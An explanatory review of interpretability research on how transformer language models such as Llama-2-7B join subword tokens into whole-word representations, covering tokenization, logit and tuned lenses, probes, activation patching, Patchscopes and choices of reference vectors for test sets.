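# How transformers represent multi-token words and concepts across their layers

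## Words, tokens and hidden states

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments. A word outside the vocabulary is split into several fragments, which often have no meaning of their own. Models still handle most such words well, so they must recover the word from its fragments somewhere in the computation. When they write such a word, they must produce it one fragment at a time. The evidence on how this happens comes from the vectors that a model computes at each position and each layer, which can also hold traces of words and concepts that the model has not written.

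### Tokens

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) call subword tokenization a near-universal step in modern transformers. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Llama-2-7B about 32,000 and Llama-3-8B about 128,000.

Tokenizers split words according to frequency, not meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Whether a word spans several tokens depends on the tokenizer, so a result based on Llama-2-7B's splits may not hold for a model with a vocabulary four times as large.

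### Hidden states, attention and the MLP

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. A stack of layers then updates this vector, and the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$. In Llama-2-7B, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers also call the running sum the residual stream.

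Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then transforms the result. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the two steps are

$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

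$$h_i^l = m_i^l + g(m_i^l W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Each attention head has its own matrices. It compares a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from every position $j$ up to and including $i$ to produce weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then sums the value vectors $h_j^{l-1} W_V$ using these weights and writes the result into position $i$. In the MLP, $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The formulas leave out layer normalization, a rescaling that modern models apply before attention and the MLP.

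After the last layer $L$ the model turns the final state into a prediction:

$$p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i) = \text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_i^L)\, W_U)$$

Here LN is the final normalization, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

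The condition $j \le i$ means that no position can use information from later ones, including later tokens of the same word. The MLP processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also describes, so only attention can carry information from a word's first token to its last, which the model needs to do to join subwords.

### How papers number the layers

Papers number layers differently. Ferrando and colleagues number the embedding 0 and the first layer's output 1. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use, does the same. According to its documentation, the list of hidden states holds the output of the embeddings followed by one entry per layer, so a model with 32 layers has 33 entries. Feucht and colleagues number the embedding −1 and the layers of Llama-2-7B from 0 to 31, and use 32 for the network's final output before it is mapped to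 the vocabulary.

Busigin and Pinter also count from 0, but they distinguish the state that enters a layer (resid_pre) from the state that leaves it (resid_post). Their resid_pre at Layer 0 is the bare embedding, and resid_post at Layer 0 is the state after one complete layer.

The vector that Ferrando and colleagues would label 1 is therefore layer 0 for Feucht and colleagues. An off-by-one error can matter. Busigin and Pinter trace the joining of English subwords in Llama-2-7B to their "Layer 1", which is the second layer of the network, so someone who looks up entry 1 in the library's list gets the state before that layer has acted.

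Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always equal the vector that the library returns separately as the last hidden state, because some models normalize or otherwise process that vector before returning it. Anyone who applies the final normalization by hand should check that the library has not already done so.

### One word, position by position

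Suppose a model is writing the sentence "She could not hide her unhappiness", and its tokenizer splits the last word into un, h and appiness. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a possible split.

| Position | What the model has as input | What its final state predicts |
|---|---|---|
| her | She could not hide her | un |
| un | … her un | h |
| h | … her un h | appiness |
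| appiness | … her unhappiness | whatever follows the word |

The model predicts each token from the state at the previous position. The state at "her" yields "un", the state at "un" yields "h", and the state at "h" yields "appiness". The model has the whole word as input only at "appiness", after it has generated the word.

A whole-word state at "appiness" therefore cannot have caused the spelling of "unhappiness". If something steered the model towards this word rather than "unease" or "disappointment", it acted at "her" or earlier, and then at "un" and "h". The state at "appiness" can still affect what comes next, because the model uses it to predict the following token and attention makes it available to every later position.

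The last subword is the first position where a model has the complete word, though it may have enough evidence to identify the word earlier. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" appears, since "Space" might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add in a footnote that this is not a hard rule, because a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

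The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist observed in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on GPT-2, that a state which starts as the token at position $i$ must become a prediction of the token at $i+1$. The more layers in which it resembles its own token, the fewer remain for this conversion. The state at "appiness", the last token of "unhappiness", may therefore represent the whole word for some layers and then a prediction of the next token, such as a full stop or "and". Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this may be why, in Llama-2-7B, their success at recovering a word from its last subword peaks in the middle layers and then declines.

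To generate text, the software picks a token from the model's final distribution, appends it to the text and feeds it back as input. The new token gets its embedding from the same table as a prompt token and passes through the same layers with the same weights. The software stores the keys and values of earlier positions, which Hugging Face's documentation describes as a way to speed up sequential decoding. Reusing them does not change the result, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones and their states therefore stay the same.

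If the token sequence is identical, the hidden states at "appiness" are the same (up to rounding) whether a person typed the word or the model generated it. Results from text the model reads therefore also hold when it generates the same text. However, a model can generate a word as a different series of tokens from the one its tokenizer would choose, and the hidden states may then differ. Averages over words in an encyclopedia may also differ from averages over words in the model's output, because a model mostly generates words to which it assigned high probability in context.

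### Lenses, probes and patches

Four methods recur in this research. The first three read a hidden state, while activation patching changes one.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post, applies the model's last step to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l) = \text{LN}(h^l)\, W_U$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens at every layer. This ranking shows how the model's prediction of the next token develops, so at "appiness" it shows predictions for the word after "unhappiness". Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word, so they compared hidden states with the input embeddings instead.

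The method also depends on the middle layers using roughly the same coordinates as the last one. That assumption holds fairly well for GPT-2 but poorly for some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the method often returned the input token in more than half the layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

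$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ to bring the output as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Belrose and colleagues obtained more accurate and less biased predictions this way. But the training target is still the next-token distribution, so a tuned lens is not specifically trained to preserve the identity of a word the model has just read.

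A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate linear probe for each layer and offset to name the token at a given position, one of the three before it, or the one after it. High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the state, but not that the model uses it, because, as Belrose and colleagues note, probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance.

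Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

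Activation patching can give different results depending on the direction of the copy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the activation is necessary. In the paper's invented example, which resembles the joining of subwords, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer's MLP combines the two and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising picks out only the neuron and misses the attention step, because restoring the head or either word alone leaves the other half of the input wrong. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and both words.

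A patch also tests only the difference between the two prompts, so the Paris and Rome pair cannot reveal components that respond the same way to all landmarks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to about 6 billion parameters, found that varying the metric and the corruption method could lead to different interpretations.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

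Discussions of whether a model "has" a word often run together three questions, and the table above shows why they come apart.

To study how a model represents a finished word, it is enough to examine the hidden states at "appiness" and later positions as the model reads ordinary text. Most work on detokenization, the joining of subwords into a whole-word representation, addresses this question.

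To find out how much of a word is present before the model writes it, we have to examine the states at earlier tokens. In "her unhappiness", where the word is split into "un", "h" and "appiness", these are the states at "her", "un" and "h". Decoding the word from the state at "appiness" doesn't show whether the earlier states represent it. Predicting "un" from the state at "her" isn't enough either, because many words begin with "un", so the test has to cover tokens beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B can be used to predict tokens two or more places ahead. At some layers, they could match the model's own later predictions with more than 48% accuracy. The same question covers retokenization, the conversion of an internal word back into tokens. Feucht and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron that might respond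 to "st" and promote "rag" on the way to "straggler".

A model can represent a concept that it never writes. Asked which city the iron tower of the 1889 World's Fair stands in, for example, it might answer "Paris" by representing the Eiffel Tower internally without naming it. Because no position holds the concept's tokens, there is no last subword to examine and no later text to check a guess against. A readout that returns one vocabulary token at a time also cannot return a multi-token name as a single result, since the name has no vocabulary entry of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies unspoken content with the J-lens, a readout based on the average effect of a hidden state on later final-layer states.

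## Choosing test words and a whole-word reference

The state at "appiness" is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, so to claim that it represents the whole word "unhappiness", a researcher has to compare it with an independent reference for that word. Researchers commonly use one of four references. The choice affects which words they can test and what a match means.

| Reference | What a match shows | What it cannot show |
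|---|---|---|
| The same word as a single token | The split word ends in nearly the same state as the whole word | Anything about words that have no token of their own |
| A sum or mean of subword vectors | Adding the parts recovers the word's place among other words | The order of the parts, or whether the model adds them |
| An ordered set of token vectors | Two words have similar tokens in the same positions | Where in the layers the model joins the tokens |
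| A label predicted by a probe | The state contains enough information to name the label | Whether the model uses that information |

### The same word as a single token

Many words that a tokenizer keeps whole can also be spelled with smaller tokens from the same vocabulary. "Table" is one token for Llama-2-7B, but an experimenter can feed the model "ta" and "ble" instead. Busigin and Pinter run each word both ways and measure canonicity, the cosine of the angle between the last subword's state and the single token's state in a late layer. Canonicity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The single token's state is a strong reference because the same model computes it for the same word at the same layer.

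Candidate words came from three English word lists, the longest with about 333,000 entries. For Llama-2-7B this left a pool of 8,933 words.

The choice of split matters as well as the choice of word. When Busigin and Pinter fed "advanced" to Llama-2-7B as "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-token distribution was almost the same as for the whole token (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.05, where 0 means identical), and it predicted continuations such as "technology". When they fed it as "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. The second split failed even though it looks more natural to an English speaker. A test set with one hand-picked split per word could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

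The main limitation of this reference is that it covers few words. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) examined the Open Multilingual WordNet, a linked set of dictionaries in many languages, and found that for most models fewer than 1% of its entries are single tokens. These are mostly frequent words. In nearly all of a model's training text, "table" is one token and seldom "ta" plus "ble", whereas a word like "unhappiness" is always split if the tokenizer has no token for it. Tests that artificially split single-token words may thus understate how well a model joins the splits it was trained on. They may also overstate it, because these words are so frequent in the training text. Words without a token of their own have no whole-token state that could be used to check this.

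### Adding the subword vectors

The sum or mean of subword vectors can be computed for any word, even one that has no single token. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it gives the same result for the sum and the mean. But testing whether the sum is a fair substitute for a single token's vector requires words that also have a single token.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran this check on 3,432 English words. They used six models from five families: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (8B), Aya-expanse-8B, Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B. All six store each word as one token and can also build it from two. When a word had several possible splits, they picked one at random in each of three runs. "Numeric", for instance, can be split into "n" and "umeric", "num" and "eric", or "numer" and "ic".

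They fed each whole word and each subword to the model on its own and took the vectors at every layer. They then combined the two subword vectors by addition, multiplication or absolute difference. Let the columns of $X$ be the combined vectors and the columns of $Y$ the whole-word vectors. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one set onto the other:

$$W^* = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \|WX - Y\|_F = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \text{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

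Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared entries, and SVD is the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. Peng and colleagues fitted $W^*$ on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. The score, precision at 1 (P@1), is the share of those 687 words whose nearest whole-word vector was the correct one.

Since $W$ preserves all lengths and angles, a high score means that the combined vectors are arranged relative to one another much as the whole-word vectors are. Before the rotation, the combined vector for "li" and "mit" may not be close to the vector for "limit".

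Addition beat the other two operations in every model. The scores followed three patterns across the layers, and they changed when Peng and colleagues fed the two subwords together, so that the second could attend to the first:

| Models | Subwords fed separately | Subwords fed together |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma 2 | High, and still high in late layers | Same pattern, somewhat higher |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | High in early layers, then a drop | Higher in late layers |
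| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the embedding, then lost almost at once | High in the middle layers |

Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same three patterns at slightly lower scores, so the differences arise in pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data causes them, but developers have not disclosed enough about it to test this.

For the Llama models, the answer depends on the procedure. Peng and colleagues take the contrast as a sign of two composition mechanisms, one of which needs both subwords in the same context and may involve more memorization. A simpler possible explanation is that the high score comes from detokenization rather than addition. If the state at "mit" already represents "limit" by the middle layers, the state at "li" may contribute little to the sum. Scoring the last-subword state alone would help distinguish the two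 explanations.

Inflected, derived and compound words such as "prepared", "intensive" and "hotpot" scored higher than root words such as "dog" and "progress" in all six models. A test set full of compounds will therefore make addition look like a better reference than it is for words in general.

The summed vectors can retain a word's properties even when their position is a poor match. A classifier trained on them could tell root words from the rest with a weighted F1 score above 80% at all depths, including the Llama layers where the geometric match had disappeared. Random guessing scored about 56%. Accuracy for word length varied more across layers. It was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered somewhat at the end.

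Combined vectors do worse without a fitted rotation. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested analogies at the embedding layer, for example by computing king − man + woman and checking how highly "queen" ranked among all vocabulary words. The correct word ranked markedly higher with whole-word vectors than with averaged subword vectors in all the models they compared.

### Keeping the tokens in order

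A sum also discards order. Gemma 2's tokenizer builds "admit" from "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") from "mit" and "ad". The two words have identical sums. Valois and colleagues use this pair to argue for keeping a word's token vectors apart. In their Frame Representation Hypothesis, a word of $t$ tokens is the matrix

$$\mathbf{W} = \big(\,u(w_1)\ \ u(w_2)\ \cdots\ u(w_t)\,\big)$$

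where $u(w)$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, its column in $W_U$. The matrix is a frame if its columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Valois and colleagues compare a frame $A$ of $k_1$ tokens with a frame $B$ of $k_2$ tokens position by position:

$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(k_1,k_2)} a_j^\top M\, b_j$$

$M$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and using it stops the directions of greatest variation from dominating the score. If every token vector has length 1 under $M$, the score for "admit" and "mitad" is the similarity between "ad" and "mit", which is close to zero when they are unrelated. Adding up each word's token vectors before comparing them would give a score of 1, because the two sums are identical.

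The formula has side effects that matter for a test set. Comparing a one-token word with a two-token word gives a single term divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so the score can't exceed about 0.71. With a three-token word, the limit is about 0.58. A one-token prefix also shifts the later tokens by one place. If a tokenizer splits "happiness" into "h" and "appiness" and "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the formula compares "h" with "un" and "appiness" with "h", so the shared ending doesn't count as a match.

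In support of the hypothesis, Valois and colleagues report that over 99% of the dictionary entries have linearly independent token vectors in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. This is a weak test, because a few distinct vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will nearly always be independent, and they note that high dimensionality makes the assumption easy to meet. The result means that words can be described as frames, but it doesn't show that a model computes with frames.

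The paper also builds a frame for each concept by taking the words that share a dictionary meaning, padding the shorter ones with zeros and finding the frame closest to the whole set. Words have positive projections onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames have projections near zero. This result is partly due to the construction, since each concept frame is a kind of average of the words it is compared with.

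Valois and colleagues then used concept frames to steer text. Their procedure picks, from the $k$ most probable next tokens, the one that best matches the target concept. With a frame for "woman" minus "man", Llama 3.1 70B's output moved further towards the concept as $k$ grew. Some increase was to be expected, because the measure of success was closely tied to the quantity the procedure maximises.

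A frame has a large limitation as a reference for hidden states because its unembedding vectors are fixed and don't change from layer to layer. Valois and colleagues compare concept frames with the model's last few output states, but they don't follow a word through the network.

### Labels predicted by a probe

A probe needs no reference vector, only a label for each occurrence of a word, so it works for words of any token count.

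Li and Subramani trained probes on 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, using annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The probes predicted each word's lexeme, or dictionary form, which groups "walk" with "walked", and its inflection, which groups "walked" with "jumped". For words split into subwords, they used the hidden state of the last subword.

At each layer they trained two probes. The linear one has a closed-form solution,

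$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

with the hidden states as rows of $X$, the labels as rows of $Y$, and a small constant $\lambda$ that discourages large weights. The other was a two-layer MLP with 64 hidden units, which can pick up patterns that no linear map can.

A flexible probe can memorize words instead of finding structure. To measure this, Li and Subramani built a control task in which every distinct word form has a random label, and trained the same probes on it. Selectivity is the difference:

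$$\text{Sel}_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}$$

These are the linear probe's results for Llama-3-8B on English, by depth in the network:

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme accuracy | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Lexeme selectivity | −0.003 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Inflection accuracy | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
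| Inflection selectivity | 0.041 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.474 | 0.497 |

Inflection stays easy to decode across layers, but lexeme accuracy falls with depth. The decline is gentle in Llama-3-8B and steep in some other models, such as DeBERTa-v3-Large, where accuracy drops from 0.914 to 0.309. Averaged over models, Turkish had the largest decline, from about 0.95 to 0.25.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as the first column shows. At the embedding, the probe reached about 0.87 accuracy on random inflection labels, almost as high as on the real ones. A single-token word has the same embedding every time it occurs, so a probe can learn any label for it.

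Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero, although their English table has values up to about 0.18. They conclude that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations, but their control task may be too strict to support that conclusion. Its random labels depend on the word form, so a state that clearly identifies the form will support the control task as well as the real one. Lexemes are nearly as numerous as word forms, so the two tasks are alike, and we should expect low selectivity even if the state identifies the word perfectly. Inflection, in contrast, has only a few categories, each shared by many words, and random labels destroy that structure. Li and Subramani mention the number of lexemes, along with word frequency, as another possible reason for the gap between lexemes and inflection.

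The MLP probes were slightly more accurate on lexemes but less selective, so part of the extra accuracy probably came from memorization. In Turkish, however, the MLP probes were more selective in several model families.

The decline in lexeme accuracy is also consistent with models assembling words in their early layers. The curves pool single-token words, whose identity is complete at the embedding, with split words, whose last subword initially represents only part of the word. Seeing the assembly would require plotting the split words separately.

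Li and Subramani also added vectors meant to change a word's inflection, such as from past tense to the "-ing" form. In most models, this flipped the probe's prediction in 98% to 100% of cases. They did not measure the effect on the text the model writes.

### One word has more than one vector

All of these comparisons become harder because the state of a word changes with its use. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and even as a single token it has a different state in each sentence once attention has acted. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how large these differences are. They averaged the states of each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$ and split the average $M[i,c]$ into four terms:

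$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the overall mean. The word term $\alpha$ captures what the uses of "walk" have in common, and the class term $\beta$ captures what different verbs have in common. The interaction $\gamma$ is the remainder.

Suppose the states were single numbers: 5 for "walk" as a noun and 9 as a verb, and 3 for "run" in both roles. The overall mean is 5, "walk" averages 2 above it, and verbs average 1 above it. Adding these gives 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

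An average over ten or twenty sentences still contains noise from those particular sentences, which would end up in any remainder. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences in half, estimated every term separately in each half, and multiplied the estimates from one half by those from the other. Noise that differs between the halves cancels on average.

They applied this to three Pythia models and three OPT-BabyLM models, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each word appeared at least ten times in each role. In the deepest layer, leaving context aside, the word term made up 66% to 85% of the structure for nouns and verbs, and 83% to 90% for subjects and objects. The interaction made up 10% to 24% and 5% to 9%, respectively, and the class term made up 4% to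 10% in both.

The interaction was below 1% at the embedding in every model, as expected for vectors that don't yet depend on the sentence, and it grew with depth. A linear prediction from the previous position explained only 8% to 21% of it in the deepest layer, so most of it was not just carried over from the preceding words. After removing the word term and the shared class direction, Houghton and colleagues could still train a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses, with 94% accuracy in Pythia 1.4B (chance is 50%).

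Some of the interaction comes from the architecture rather than from stored knowledge about "walk" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. Even when a language contained no interaction, networks with a nonlinear activation represented a small one, which was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks can't produce an interaction from such input.

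Most of the variation between individual states in the deepest layer came from the specific sentence. The word accounted for 19% to 38%, the class for 1% to 3%, the interaction for 2% to 8%, and the sentence for the remaining 56% to 72%. If a split word appears in one sentence and its single-token version in another, most of the difference between them may therefore come from the sentences rather than the split. A reference taken from the word in isolation has the same problem. Both versions should appear at the same position in the same sentence.

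Almost all of the test words were single tokens. Pythia's tokenizer split none of them and OPT-BabyLM's split only eight, so the shares may differ for words that a model has to assemble from several tokens.

### When a few dimensions dominate

Even a well-chosen reference can mislead if the comparison is a raw cosine:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100, and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Removing the first component, which they share, leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If the first component is large for every word and the others distinguish one word from another, the raw cosine is close to 1 even for two vectors that have nothing word-specific in common.

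Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. In models with such outliers, one or two directions could account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. Raw cosine similarity in those layers mainly measures those directions, and a value of 0.9 in one model is not comparable with 0.9 in another.

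A partial remedy is to subtract the average state $\mu$ at that layer and compute $\cos(x-\mu,\ y-\mu)$. The average has to come from a large sample of other words, because any two distinct vectors have a cosine of −1 when centred on their own mean. In the example, centring this way would give (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5).

Subtracting the mean doesn't change how much a dimension varies from word to word, so Houghton and colleagues also divided each dimension by its standard deviation. This rescaling hardly changed the size of the interaction. It reduced the overlap between the word and class terms from 0.0234 to 0.0055 in Pythia 1.4B, but left it almost the same in the largest OPT-BabyLM model. Rescaling also gives weight to small dimensions that the model's later layers may largely ignore, so it is safest to report results both with and without it.

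Any cosine also needs a baseline from unrelated or wrong words. Busigin and Pinter's paired words share one subword, and in Llama-2-7B the late-layer state of one split word had a cosine of about 0.43 with the whole-token state of the other. A score of 0.5 for the correct word would barely exceed that baseline. P@1 is less affected because it depends only on whether the correct word is closer than its competitors.

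### A checklist for the test set

- Frequency: record how common each word is and compare words within the same frequency band. Li and Subramani found that rare lexemes accounted for most of their lexeme probes' errors. Without matching, a comparison between single-token and split words is partly one between common and rare words.
- Token count: report words of two, three and more tokens separately, and publish the exact splits. For artificial splits, sample several per word. Keep naturally split words in their own group, and note which words are compounds or inflected forms.
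- Context: place both versions of a word in the same sentences, and use enough sentences to average out their effect. Houghton and colleagues required ten per grammatical role. Keep noun and verb uses apart, and don't mix words in isolation with words in running text.
- Nonword controls: include token sequences that form no word, as for the probe with which Kaplan and colleagues separated words from nonwords. One way to build them is to recombine the parts of real test words. "Folder" as "fo" and "lder" and "poor" as "po" and "or" yield "foor" and "polder", but "polder" is a real word, so check each result against a dictionary. Because the fragments are the same in both groups, a probe can't succeed just by learning which fragments tend to end a word.

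## Decoding a finished word from its last token

If a model joins "un", "h" and "appiness" into a word, the hidden state at "appiness" should differ from the state at the end of a sequence that forms no word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B and then decoded words from the states at their last tokens. They take the results as evidence for an inner lexicon, a set of words that the model treats as units even though its tokenizer splits them.

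### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues sampled 10,000 words from the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of digitized books. Of these, 53% had two tokens, 37.3% had three and the rest had four. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping first tokens first and last tokens last, so the "ing" of "directing" stayed a suffix. Their probe classified the state at each last token by the labels of the four nearest states in the training set, which held 80% of the words and nonwords.

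Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13, and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same trend. The real words that the probe rejected, such as "Unitarianism", were often rare and complex, and the nonwords it accepted, such as "nonwith", tended to look like real words.

The probe could have succeeded just by detecting familiar token sequences. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. That token co-occurs with its neighbours as regularly as the last one does, but the word isn't complete yet. Accuracy reached only 61%, and they conclude that the signal depends on the whole word. The control isn't fully matched, because a word's last token has one more token before it, which gives more evidence that the sequence is familiar.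 Comparing complete two-token words with the first two tokens of longer words would remove that difference.

### Split words and the input embeddings

A yes-or-no label doesn't show which word a state represents. For words with a token of their own, the model's input embedding for that token provides a fixed target. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words of more than three characters from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and split each one at random into two to five tokens. "Cats", for example, becomes "ca" and "ts". They fed these to the model after the 100 tokens that came before the word in the article. At each layer they compared the last subword's state $h^l$ with the input embedding $e_t$ of every token in the vocabulary $V$:

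$$\hat{t}_l = \underset{t \in V}{\arg\max}\ e_t^\top h^l$$

The word counts as retrieved at layer $l$ if $\hat{t}_l$ is its original single token.

This method is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which scores candidates for the next token. After "She has two cats", the next token might be "and", so $W_U$ should give "cats" a low score at "ts" even if the model has recognized the word perfectly. A high score would mean that the model predicts a second "cats". The input embeddings are the vectors a model uses for tokens it has read, so they are the better target for the current word. Kaplan and colleagues tried both cosine similarity and the dot product on words split before a suffix and got almost the same curve.

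The distinction disappears in models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output. In those models, a match can mean either that the model has read the word or that it predicts the word next.

In Llama-2-7B, the retrieval rate began to rise after layer 4, was high by layer 8 and peaked above 80% around layer 15. The readout was correct in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words. Removing the preceding text lowered the rates only slightly, so the model relied mostly on the subwords.

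Kaplan and colleagues also split words by misspelling them. They swapped two adjacent characters, deleted one or inserted one, which forced the tokenizer to use smaller pieces:

| Change to "development" | Tokens |
|---|---|
| develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| develoment | de, vel, oment |
| develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

The state at the last token of a misspelled word matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer, again around layer 15, and 66% of the time in at least one layer. The tokens of "develfopment" don't spell "development" in any order, so adding them up can't explain a match. The model must also use learned information about which words are likely.

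The model may join a word's tokens well before the layer at which a readout succeeds. Busigin and Pinter trace the joining in Llama-2-7B to layer 1, long before the readout's peak at layer 15. A state may identify a word well before it resembles that word's input embedding. Even when "cats" is a single token, its state drifts away from its input embedding as the layers add context. Applying the same readout to unsplit words would show how many of the misses come from the split and how many from this drift.

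### Asking the model to repeat the word

"Unhappiness" has no embedding of its own in Llama-2-7B, so there is no vector to compare its state with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had introduced. It moves a hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model put it into words:

1. Run the source text and save the state $h_i^l$ at the word's last subword, position $i$, after layer $l$.
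2. Run a target prompt that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's vector with the saved state.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it writes the word.

In general form, the replacement is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{l^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^l)$$

where the bar marks the target run, $i^*$ and $l^*$ are the position and layer that receive the state, and $f$ is an optional transformation. The logit lens is a special case that sends the state straight to the last layer unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues inserted it at the input instead, so that it passed through the whole network again. Their target prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the state in place of X.

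The model never received such vectors as input during training. Even so, Llama-2-7B wrote out the correct multi-token word in 64% of cases when the states came from layers 5 to 7. The rate rose steeply around layers 3 and 4 and declined after layer 7. Llama-2-7B decoded 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer, and Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B decoded a larger share.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information to the inserted state. These layers can't add anything from the source text, because the target prompt doesn't contain it. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can produce the word from this state, possibly with help from its general knowledge, but it doesn't show that the state contains every letter.

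The readout can also return partial or mistaken interpretations. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, the output first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. The first two descriptions fit the token "Great" but not the whole name.

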